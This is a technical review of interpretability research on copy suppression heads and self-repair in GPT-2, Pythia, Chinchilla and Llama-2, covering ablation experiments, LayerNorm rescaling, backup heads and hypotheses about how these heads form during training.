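In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the proverb, the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

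Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. The replacement usually has almost no direct effect on the token in question, so the change in direct effect is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. They also shift the logits at each position so that they average zero, because otherwise a change that raised every logit equally, without changing the probabilities, could look like repair.

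Self-repair can be negative. If L10H7 lowers a token's score by 2 and removing it raises the score by only 1.2, the self-repair is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, because some later component has taken over part of the suppression. For a head that had been raising the token's score, a negative value instead means that the later layers got worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside.

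### Removing the Name Movers

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in the IOI task, where Wang and colleagues had already noticed that other heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are gone. They ablated the three Name Movers and recorded how much each later head and MLP layer contributed to the logit difference, both before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of the repair that belongs to component c is

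share of c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over all later components of (y − x)

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. Both heads lower the correct name's score in the intact model, and lower it less once the Name Movers are removed.

The total in this formula is a net figure, because some components may contribute less after the ablation. An invented example shows the effect on the shares:

| Component | Before | After | Change | Share |
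|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 62.5% |
| Backup head | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 50% |
| MLP layer | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −12.5% |

Here the negative head provides 1.0 of the 1.8 points of upward change, or about 56%, but the formula gives 62.5%. The 39% could overstate the two negative heads' share in the same way. It is also a share of the repair that took place, so it doesn't show how much of the lost logit difference came back.

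It is unclear whether McDougall and colleagues removed all three Name Movers or only the two in layer 9. They write that they ablated all three, but the chart's caption mentions only the ones in layer 9, and the chart groups the third, L10H0, with the later heads. If they left L10H0 in place, its response counts as part of the repair, and the 39% is a share of a different total than if they had removed all three.

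McDougall and colleagues argue that the 39% is almost entirely copy suppression. To support this, they replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the Name Movers, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. In the intact model, both negative heads attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. After the replacement, the difference in attention averaged 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

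They conclude that the Name Movers entirely control the negative heads on this task. This fits L11H10 well, but L10H7 still had a small preference for the correct name, so something else must contribute. A head that attends equally to "Mary" and "John" may still lower the scores of both names by similar amounts, which would hardly change the logit difference.

### Backup heads

Components other than the two negative heads account for 61% of the repair. Much of that comes from backup heads, which contribute little to the logit difference in the intact model but start copying the correct name when the Name Movers are removed.

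Backup heads respond to the Name Movers in the opposite way from negative heads:

| Kind of head | When the Name Movers copy a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to it more | lowers its score |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its score |

Removing the Name Movers makes the negative heads attend less to the correct name and lower its score less. It also makes the backup heads attend more to that name and raise its score more. Both changes increase the correct name's score.

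McDougall and colleagues checked the middle column of this table in the weights. They computed

(W_OV · MLP0(W_E))ᵀ · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

where W_OV belongs to a Name Mover and W_QK to a head in a later layer. The left-hand factor is what the Name Mover writes when it attends to a name, and the matrix shows how that output, used as a query, changes the later head's attention to each name. They did this for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. For each name, they ranked the attention it gets when the Name Mover copies that same name against the attention it gets when the Name Mover copies each of the others. A median rank of 1 means that copying "Mary" draws the later head to "Mary" more than copying any other name does. A rank of 141 means that it draws the head there least.

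| Later head | Kind | Median rank, by Name Mover |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1 for both in layer 9 |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1 for all three |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138 and 139 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 114 and 134 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136 and 138 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 for all three |

A head that ignored the Name Movers would have a median rank near 71. The negative heads rank at one extreme and the backup heads near the other. L10H6 is the least clear case.

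L10H0 is itself a Name Mover, but its ranks are 112 and 140, so it too tends to avoid names that the layer 9 Name Movers have already copied. Conversely, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. Name Movers and backup heads seem to differ partly in which come first in the model.

### What the later heads respond to

In the simplest version of copy suppression, the Name Movers write a vector along the unembedding direction of "Mary", and that direction makes L10H7 attend to "Mary". If the same direction also made the backup heads attend less to "Mary", one signal would explain both kinds of repair.

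McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing what the later heads' queries receive from the Name Movers. One version kept only the part of the change along the correct name's unembedding direction, and the other removed that part. They made the same edit to L10H7's output because L11H10 also responds to it, and they held the final rescaling factor fixed.

Removing the unembedding direction from the Name Movers' output made little difference to what most backup heads contributed. Most of the signal that controls these heads must therefore lie in the rest of that output, perpendicular to the unembedding. A second experiment supports this. Adding more of L9H9's output to a backup head's query should lower the head's attention to the correct name, but adding only the part along the unembedding didn't produce the expected drop.

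The negative heads respond to both parts of the Name Movers' output, the part along the unembedding direction and the perpendicular part, which also affects L10H7's attention on ordinary text. This weakens the claim that the 39% is almost entirely copy suppression, because the Name Movers control how much L10H7 suppresses partly through a signal that doesn't show up in the logit lens as a prediction of "Mary". The 39% fits the definition of copy suppression only if the definition's second step includes any signal from the heads that made the prediction.

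Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation of the remaining signal, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the current state is a draft of the prediction, and each layer refines it. Several heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it, and its output also marks the job as done. When that head is missing, so is the mark, and a later head does the job instead.

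They found some support for this hypothesis. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names. In GPT-2 Medium, adding three times the output of head L21H1 to the head's own input lowered its direct effect. They also list evidence against the hypothesis, such as the anecdotal observation that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

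### How L11H10 makes up for L10H7

Negative heads can compensate for the removal of other negative heads as well as copying heads. L11H10 is one layer after L10H7, so it reads a residual stream in which L10H7 has already lowered the copied token's score. L11H10 suppresses a token less when its score is lower, so it suppresses the copied token more if L10H7 is removed.

In an invented example, "love" has a score of 4 before either head acts. L10H7 subtracts 2, leaving 2, and L11H10 then subtracts 0.5, leaving 1.5. With L10H7 ablated, L11H10 acts on a score of 4 and subtracts 1.5, leaving 2.5. Removing L10H7 therefore raises the final score by 1, half of the 2 points it subtracted directly.

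McDougall and colleagues tested for this by hiding L10H7's output from the later components while keeping its direct effect on the logits. In the invented example, L10H7 still subtracts 2, but L11H10 now responds to the full 4 and subtracts 1.5, so the two heads together suppress "love" too far, to 0.5.

When the researchers hid L10H7's output from all later components, removing its indirect effects, the loss rose by 0.0016. When they let L11H10 receive the real output and hid it only from the other later components, the loss rose by only 0.0008, as expected if the extra suppression is harmful.

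The nearly unchanged KL divergence is harder to explain, because much stronger suppression by L11H10 should also have changed the predictions. The loss result supports the account, but directly measuring L11H10's attention in this experiment would provide stronger evidence.

### The Hydra effect

These experiments use a small model, and the 39% comes from a task with only two names to choose from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts to reduce noise.

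Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers. In most layers, the fall was smaller.

In the examples McGrath and colleagues give, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLP layers often lower the score of the top token, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted that token is ablated.

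They use a toy equation to separate the two cases. A component receives an input u and writes x, which normally equals u. The output is y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component:

| Type of response | f when x = u | f when the researcher sets x to 0 | Output y in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | u | u |

Ablating a component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and backup. In erasure, a later component was already cancelling its contribution in the intact model, while in backup, another component makes that contribution once the first is removed. Copy suppression is a partial erasure, since L10H7 usually removes only some of the score that the copying heads added.

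Like L10H7, the late MLP layers lower confident predictions, but they also do this for words that don't appear in the prompt. The prompt about Honus Wagner doesn't contain "baseball", so an attention head couldn't suppress that word by attending to an earlier copy.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response tracked the damage most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how closely the response followed the size of the damage, not how much of the damage it repaired. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the Hydra effect, but also report that almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less. Most of the repair in the late layers therefore has the same form as copy suppression.

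Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components. McGrath and colleagues write that they disprove this, because their model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

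### Repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on large samples of web text and other training data, usually a million tokens. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, since a head has little effect on most tokens.

For many heads in all of these model families, later layers partly compensated when the head was removed. Removing a head usually still lowered the logit of the correct token, but by less than the head's direct effect.

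The repair also varied greatly from token to token. It was far smaller than the direct effect for some tokens and larger for others, where the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had almost no relation to how far the logit moved when the head was removed. A rule such as "the later layers restore 70% of every late head's effect" doesn't hold on this data.

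The 70% from McGrath and colleagues and the 39% from McDougall and colleagues are averages over narrow tests. In the IOI task, all the prompts have nearly the same form and the same heads do the copying each time, so the repair is unusually regular.

### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the heads and MLP of each layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. The repair there can only come from LayerNorm, which rescales the final state before the unembedding.

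LayerNorm divides the final state by a factor S that is proportional to the state's size. If ablating a head changes the factor from S to S′, the token's logit changes by

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Before rescaling, removing the head changes the token's total by S times the change in direct effect. Dividing this new total by S′ instead of S multiplies the result by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit then gives the two terms of the formula.

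Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. LayerNorm's 2% rescaling has repaired 0.19, more than a third of the direct effect, because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than any single head's contribution.

The repair requires the ablation to shrink the final state, so that S is larger than S′. A head that strongly raises the right token's score tends to write in the same direction as other parts of the model, so removing its output makes the total smaller. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The state shrank for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% when they replaced the head's output with zero.

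Ablating a head usually makes the state smaller, which spreads the logits further apart and makes the model more confident in whichever token has the highest logit. Entropy neurons have the opposite effect.

Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30%, but they are inconsistent about what the 30% is a share of. In their introduction and discussion, they describe it as a share of the self-repair, but they measured LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect. If the total repair on a token were half of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair.

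The method also inflates the average. Rushing and Nanda calculated the share for each token, then capped it between 0 and 100% because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. If LayerNorm repaired all of the direct effect on half of the tokens and did equal damage on the other half, the true average would be zero, but capping would turn the damage into zeros and give an average of 50%. They warn that the figure is best read as a sign that the effect exists, and note that it could mean the LayerNorm repair is larger than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

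McDougall and colleagues calculated the 39% from the IOI task by dividing the repair among the heads and MLP layers. Their formula has no separate term for this LayerNorm rescaling.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. They call the mechanism anti-erasure. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. L10H7 compensates in the same way, but it is an attention head rather than a neuron.

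A few neurons often produce much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron repaired 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and lowered it less after the head was removed. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's score.

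The neurons that do the repair differ between texts. In the Pythia-160M test, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. By contrast, L10H7's weights make it suppress almost any word in the vocabulary. A head can get the word to suppress from the token it attends to, while a neuron always writes in the same direction, so a neuron that lowers "Mary" can't do the same for every other name.

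The response is spread over many neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly change when they ablate a head. The other 40% each change a little, some towards repair and some against it, so many of the changes cancel. The neurons that repair most can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Rushing, McGrath and Nanda all worked on the original copy suppression paper, so the studies by Rushing and Nanda and by McGrath and colleagues are not fully independent of it. More recent work by other researchers supports the main idea, though it doesn't seem to re-measure the 39% figure.

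*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of why compression harms larger models more, has the clearest test outside GPT-2 of whether copy suppression weakens when the heads that copy are removed. It removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the backup heads responded more and copy suppression weakened, until almost none of it was left after the tenth removal. This is the expected result if suppression depends on copying.

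The same study distinguished copy suppression heads from backup heads by leaving the retrieval heads in place but removing their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads then lowered the answer's score by less, much as expected if they respond directly to the copied prediction. The backup heads barely changed, or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the study ablated the retrieval heads completely. The signal they respond to must therefore reach them at least partly by another route, perhaps through components in between. This adds to the evidence from GPT-2 Small that backup heads respond to something other than the predicted token.

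*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the same argument more generally, claiming that much of what looks like compensation is opposition already present in the intact model, which deletion removes. In the IOI task, seven heads followed its proposed rule for how a component's effect should vary with the size of the intervention. All seven were counterweights, meaning that they already opposed the signal before anyone removed it. L10H7 and L11H10 fit this description well. But the result covers only heads that the method could reach and that followed the rule, so it doesn't show that every backup head is a counterweight.

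*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head that fits the older picture of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 when the Name Movers are removed. The head isn't completely idle before the ablation, since it already gives the correct name 29% of its attention. The paper's method identifies such heads by measuring how much more the model depends on each one after losing the Name Movers. Ablating this head in the intact model would have made it look unimportant.

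In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on the IOI task increased the self-repair of the Name Mover L9H9. The paper suggests that the number of backup heads may have grown, but describes these results as initial. Part of the increase could come from L9H9 becoming stronger. If fine-tuning doubled the head's direct effect and later layers still offset the same share, the repair in logits would also double.

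### Recovery from a damaged input

Language models can also recover from damage to their prompts. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, misspelled or replaced parts of prompts and studied when models still gave the right answer. They describe this recovery as related to compensation for a removed component but distinct from it.

In their experiments the network is intact but has to work from poor information. No one has removed the copying head that the suppressor opposes, so release of suppression can't explain the recovery as it explains self-repair. They found that early layers deal with the damaged positions, while later layers build the answer at the undamaged positions and finally at the position where the model makes its prediction.

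Garg and Beck trained a small model on number sequences, then corrupted its input and also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to its level without the ablation, so the recovery doesn't seem to depend on the heads of any single layer, though the average could hide one layer that matters more than the rest. The recovery may be spread over many layers, or other layers may have compensated for the missing heads.

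### Judging a component by ablation

Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable measure of what a component does. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and later components restore 70% of that when A is removed. Head B adds 0.5, and later components don't compensate for its removal. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.3, and ablating B lowers it by 0.5. Ranking heads by ablation would put B first, even though A adds twice as much in the intact model.

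The direct effect of 1.0, by contrast, overstates how much head A matters to the final prediction if late MLP layers always undo part of what A writes. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is a problem when interpreting a layer by applying the unembedding to its output. There may be no general answer to which number is A's true effect, since the direct effect describes what A writes and the effect of removing A describes how the whole model depends on it.

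The order of the ablations matters too. If a search removed the Name Movers first, L10H7 would have little left to suppress, so removing it next would change almost nothing and the search could discard it as irrelevant. McDougall and colleagues add that methods that look only for components that help with a task may miss negative heads and so misrepresent how the model works.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for one common use of ablation, finding the circuit of components behind a behavior. Researchers only have to decide whether each component belongs to the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair shrinks their measured effects but rarely hides them. The risk is greater for borderline components, and for narrow tasks in which the repair may be complete. IOI is a narrow task with strong repair, so ablation may be unreliable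 there.

Some of the repair is also a product of the experiment. An ablation can put the network into a state that no real text would produce and that it was not trained to handle. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed self-repair was intentional, but then found that LayerNorm causes part of it as a side effect. They recommend holding the LayerNorm factor fixed and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. They also suggest ablating single paths instead of whole components.

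The main measurements of L10H7 already use single paths. When McDougall and colleagues removed the head's direct effect, later components still received its real output, so L11H10 could not compensate. An ordinary ablation of L10H7 would let L11H10 take over some of the suppression. Comparing the two results would show how much the model relies on L10H7 in particular and how much it relies on having some head that suppresses copies.

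## Do other models have copy suppression heads?

Most measurements of copy suppression come from GPT-2 Small, but there was an early hint of similar heads in much larger models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises that token's score. In models with more than 16 layers, the researchers found a few heads that attended to the same place but lowered the token's score. They called these anti-copying prefix-search heads and did not explain them.

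Some attention heads attend to the same tokens as induction heads but lower those tokens' scores. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads and suspected that they were copy suppression heads. Suppose a string of random words contains "lamp river" and later "lamp" again. An induction head finds the first "lamp" and raises the score of "river". A copy suppression head in a later layer then detects that "river" is being predicted, attends back to the earlier "river" and lowers its score. It attends to the same token as the induction head without comparing the two occurrences of "lamp".

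### Comparing the two kinds of suppression

If this is right, heads that suppress names in the IOI task should also suppress repeated random tokens. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from GPT-style models, Pythia models and small models that use an activation function called SoLU:

anti-induction score = −(head's direct effect on the logit of the repeated token)

copy suppression score = −(head's direct effect on the logit of the correct name in IOI)

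A positive score means the head lowers the right answer's logit. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small ranked first on both scores. McDougall and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two scores among heads where both are positive, but they give no coefficient.

The claim covers only these heads because a negative score means that a head raises the right answer, and copy suppression makes no prediction about such heads. But this limit excludes any head that suppresses on one task and copies on the other, and a head like that would be evidence against a shared mechanism. A few very strong heads, such as L10H7, could also account for much of the correlation if most of the others have scores near zero.

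A second, more convincing comparison used ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues picked positions where the logit lens's top prediction already appeared in the text, then measured how much each head lowered that token's score by attending to it. No head suppressed on web text and copied on random tokens, or the reverse. Some heads suppressed in only one of the two tests, so anti-induction and copy suppression overlap but are not identical.

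These scores mostly test the last step of copy suppression, in which the head lowers a token's score. They don't show that the head attends to a token because earlier layers predict it. An anti-induction head could instead search for the repeated text itself, as an induction head does. One test would be to remove the induction heads in earlier layers and check whether the later head still attends to "river".

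McDougall and colleagues present evidence that some heads in models as large as "Pythia-6B", presumably the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, lower the scores of tokens the model is about to copy. They conclude that these are copy suppression heads, which is a slightly stronger claim than the evidence supports. They acknowledge that they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

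### GPT-2 Medium

The best evidence about attention in another model comes from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In their 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues ran their weight test for the QK circuit on all 384 heads to find the ones that attend most strongly to the token the model predicts. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most lowered the score of the correct name in the IOI task.

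Two heads picked at random would both be in that group of three about once in 24,500 tries. The weight test uses no IOI sentences, so the agreement is good evidence that the heads do the same thing in both settings. But the test missed one of the three, and GPT-2 Medium is the model most similar to GPT-2 Small. OpenAI trained both on the same kind of text, and each uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding.

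### Pythia

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models without dropout and gave them separate embedding and unembedding matrices. McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression in them, though it was weaker, so copy suppression heads can form without dropout or a shared matrix. The strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and in GPT models that Stanford researchers trained, all of which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

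*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) covers the IOI circuit in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers scored the importance of each connection between components, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. In all of these models, Name Mover Heads and copy suppression heads together carry out the last step of the circuit.

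The copy suppression heads in these Pythia circuits help with the task by lowering the score of "John", the repeated name, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high scores before the Pythia heads act, and the heads then lower the score of the name that appears more often.

This could follow from ordinary copy suppression. If the earlier layers predict both names equally and the head gives every mention the same attention score, "John" gets two thirds of the attention on the names because it appears twice. The head then lowers the logit for "John" about twice as much as the logit for "Mary".

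The method may also have favored this result. To follow the circuit through training, Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation reduced the logit difference, which excludes any head that lowers the right name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the heads that their analysis identified in Pythia 160M, and some of them do lower the right name:

| Heads in Pythia 160M | Label | Effect in IOI |
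|---|---|---|
| L8H2, L8H10, L9H4, L10H7 | Name Mover | raise the right name |
| L8H9 | positive copy suppression | lowers the wrong name |
| L9H5 | negative copy suppression | lowers the right name |
| L9H1 | negative name mover | lowers the names it attends to |

"Positive" and "negative" here refer to whether the head helps with the task, since both kinds of copy suppression head lower a score. The L10H7 in this table is unrelated to the one in GPT-2 Small. Heads in the same layer have no natural order, so a head's number only identifies it within its own model.

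The heads may lower different names because they are in different layers. L8H9 can't respond to any of the listed Name Movers, because two are in its own layer and the other two come later. L9H1 and L9H5 can respond to the two in layer 8. If all three heads suppress whatever the model predicts just before their layer, L8H9 may act while the model still favors "John", and the layer 9 heads after it has started to favor "Mary". Applying the logit lens before layers 8 and 9 would test this.

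### Suppressing a prediction or a repeat?

Dahiya and Blondin also arrived at L8H9 in their search by mean ablation, which they repeated in two larger Pythia models:

| Model | Heads in the model | Head chosen | Attention to the second "John" | Direct push on "John" | Fall in logit difference without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
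| Pythia 1B | 128 | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

In the smallest model, the loss of 2.66 is about 70% of the full logit difference of 3.79. Without the head, the three models still chose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, from smallest to largest.

It is less clear that these are copy suppression heads in the strict sense. L8H9 gives 93% of its attention to the second "John". If it attended to the name just because the model was about to predict it, the first "John" should get substantial attention too. L8H9 may instead be responding to a signal at the second mention that marks the name as a repeat, whether or not the model is about to predict it.

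The evidence that suppression in Pythia depends on a prediction comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, which reports that suppression in Pythia 410M faded as the heads that retrieve the answer were removed. The suppressing heads there lowered the score of the right answer, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. The dependence is therefore better established for heads that lower the right answer's score than for heads like L8H9 that lower the wrong answer's score.

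Retraining the same architecture can also change which heads matter. Dahiya and Blondin examined two versions of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers trained independently. The most important suppressing head was L10H10 in the first version and L10H7 in the second. Replacing that head lowered the logit difference from 3.41 to 1.48 in the first and from 3.65 to 2.14 in the second. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small also has a head labeled L10H7, but it hurts performance on the task, so the shared label is a coincidence. The selection method finds only heads that help, so the retrained models may also have heads that lower the right name's score.

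Dahiya and Blondin also tested OLMo-1B, an open model from 2024, but only by replacing the whole residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. This reduced the logit difference by 5.14, from 4.43 to below zero. OLMo uses information stored at that position, but the experiment can't show whether any head suppresses a token.

### Llama-2 and the effect of size

Llama-2 7B and 13B were the largest models in which McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression. The clearest candidates were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. Both heads suppress copying on ordinary text and on repeated random tokens, but their direct effects are much smaller than those of the strongest heads in small models. Other Llama-2 heads suppress copying on ordinary text but not on the random tokens.

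On the IOI task, the direct effects were even smaller, and the heads didn't divide into some that raise the correct name's score and others that lower it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 solves the task in a different way, perhaps without attending directly to the name. If the heads pass information to later MLP layers, which then produce the answer, the direct effect would miss much of the heads' contribution.

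They explain the weaker suppression by saying that models with more attention heads spread a behavior over more of them. This is plausible, since Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads and GPT-2 Small has 144. But to show it, they would need to measure the total suppression across all heads, not just the largest effects. Suppose one head in a small model lowers a copied token's score by 2 points. Eight heads in a large model that each lower it by 0.25 would provide the same total suppression, but two such heads would provide only a quarter of it. The strongest head in the large model has the same effect in both cases, so measuring it can't show whether the suppression is spread out or weaker overall.

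Total copy suppression may actually be lower in large models, because a better model may less often copy with too much confidence. Late MLP layers might also do some of the suppression, as in the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

Llama-2 also differs from GPT-2 in its architecture and training text, so comparing the two families can't isolate the effect of size. The Pythia models are better for this because they share a design and training data. Their number of heads doesn't rise steadily with size, which makes it possible to separate the effects of head count and size a little. In Dahiya and Blondin's results, the direct push on the repeated name is weakest in the 410M model, which has the most heads, and strongest in the 1B model, which has the fewest.

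This ordering fits the idea that the number of heads matters more than the number of parameters. But it comes from only three models, and the same change in a token's score may affect the probabilities differently in each. The effect of replacing the head follows a different order, shrinking steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published tests for copy suppression heads in models released in 2025 or 2026, although a brief search could have missed some. Even Dahiya and Blondin's October 2026 paper uses models released between 2021 and 2024. Its method requires many saved versions of a model from different points in training, which few developers publish.

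Testing the finished model requires much less. Researchers could compute the ordinary-text score for a recent open-weight model using only its weights and some text, then add up the suppression over all heads. No one has done this yet, so we don't know whether copy suppression matters in models of the size people now use, and the weak results in Llama-2 are a reason not to assume that it does.

### Different heads with similar names

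L1H5, a head in GPT-2 Small, is sometimes said to suppress "self-attention". It attends from a token to others of the same category, so "dog" attends to "cat" and "horse" but not to itself or to another "dog". This differs from copy suppression, in which a head attends strongly to a token and lowers its score. L1H5 also compares the tokens in the text with each other, without using the model's predictions.

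Its weights show how it does this. The symmetric part of its QK matrix, which gives two tokens the same score in either order, splits into 64 directions. Of these, 33 have a negative weight, so tokens that agree along them get a lower attention score. In an invented example with two directions, weighted 2 and −3, "dog" is (1, 1) and "cat" is (1, −1), where the first number means "animal" and the second tells the two apart. "Dog" then scores 2 − 3 = −1 with itself and 2 + 3 = 5 with "cat".

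The phrase "negative heads" also appears in research on models that answer "no" too often to yes-or-no questions. There it refers to heads that push the model toward "no" by attending to that word when the prompt lists the possible answers. In the copy suppression literature, a negative head makes a word it attends to less likely.

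## Why do such heads form during training?

Copy suppression heads formed in both the GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which different organizations trained on different text, so something about learning to predict the next token seems to favor them. McDougall and colleagues write that they don't know what it is. In an appendix, they offer three hypotheses that they call speculative and propose a test for each.

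They also warn that the main way a head lowers the loss after training may not be the reason it formed. For example, L10H7 suppresses "prison" when it attends to "prisons", but it may have started doing so long after it formed. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 Small, so nobody can study how L10H7 developed during training, and evidence about how such heads form has to come from other models.

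### The three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that negative heads form to curb overconfidence, since raising a probability that is already close to 100% brings diminishing returns. The calibration measurements on L10H7 fit this hypothesis, but McDougall and colleagues say the measurements also fit the other two. They propose testing it with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers would take the checkpoints where the head is just forming, find the passages where it lowers the loss most, and check whether the model had been nearly certain of the wrong token.

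The second explanation is that the heads correct naive copying. Most English words have what McDougall and colleagues call the "update property", meaning that seeing the word once makes it more likely to appear again. Early heads may learn to copy on this basis, and negative heads may then form to restrain them. The evidence is the "love and love" example, but it comes from the finished model, so it is weak evidence of how the head began. A better test would be whether negative heads form at the same time as other heads start copying.

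The third explanation involves shared embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the logit that a token gets from its own embedding is the squared length of its vector, which is always positive. For example, if the vectors for "love" and "war" both had length 3 and their cosine similarity were 0.3, the embedding alone would add 9 to the logit of "love" and 2.7 to the logit of "war" at the position of "love". The model would therefore start with a bias toward predicting "love love". A head that attends to its own position and suppresses the token there would cancel this bias. To test this explanation, one could check whether negative heads attend mostly to their own position early in training.

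Shared embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia has separate matrices and still has copy suppression heads, though weaker ones.

The function words that L10H7 doesn't suppress are no help in choosing between the three hypotheses, because McDougall and colleagues find these exceptions compatible with all of them.

### Why not just copy less?

The naive copying hypothesis does not explain why training would produce heads that suppress copying. Training adjusts all the heads at once, so if the early heads copy too strongly, weakening them would seem to be the simplest fix.

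A separate head may correct the scores of repeated words in a way that weaker copying can't. Suppose that three heads each add 1 to a repeated word's score when active, and that sometimes one is active and sometimes all three are. Because the heads respond partly to the same evidence, the best totals would be 1 and 2, not 1 and 3. Scaling every head down to two thirds gives 0.67 and 2, so the first total is too low. A later head that subtracts 1 only when the total is 3 gets both cases right. L10H7 behaves roughly like this, since it attends more to a word when the earlier layers predict it more strongly.

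If this is why the head exists, the overconfidence and naive copying hypotheses describe much the same correction. They would still differ on how confident the copied predictions were when the head began to form, which can be measured only on checkpoints saved during training.

### A period when Pythia prefers the wrong name

EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. Dahiya and Blondin ran the IOI test on them and found that the 160M, 410M and 1B models all go through an early period when they usually score the repeated name above the correct one. Their accuracy in choosing between the two names starts near 50%, falls to 32%, 29% and 36% respectively, and later rises to nearly 100%. Accuracy is lowest at step 2000 of 143,000 for the two smaller models and at step 1000 for the largest.

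The models were improving overall at the time. On a fixed sample of the training text, the 160M model's loss fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 at step 1000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

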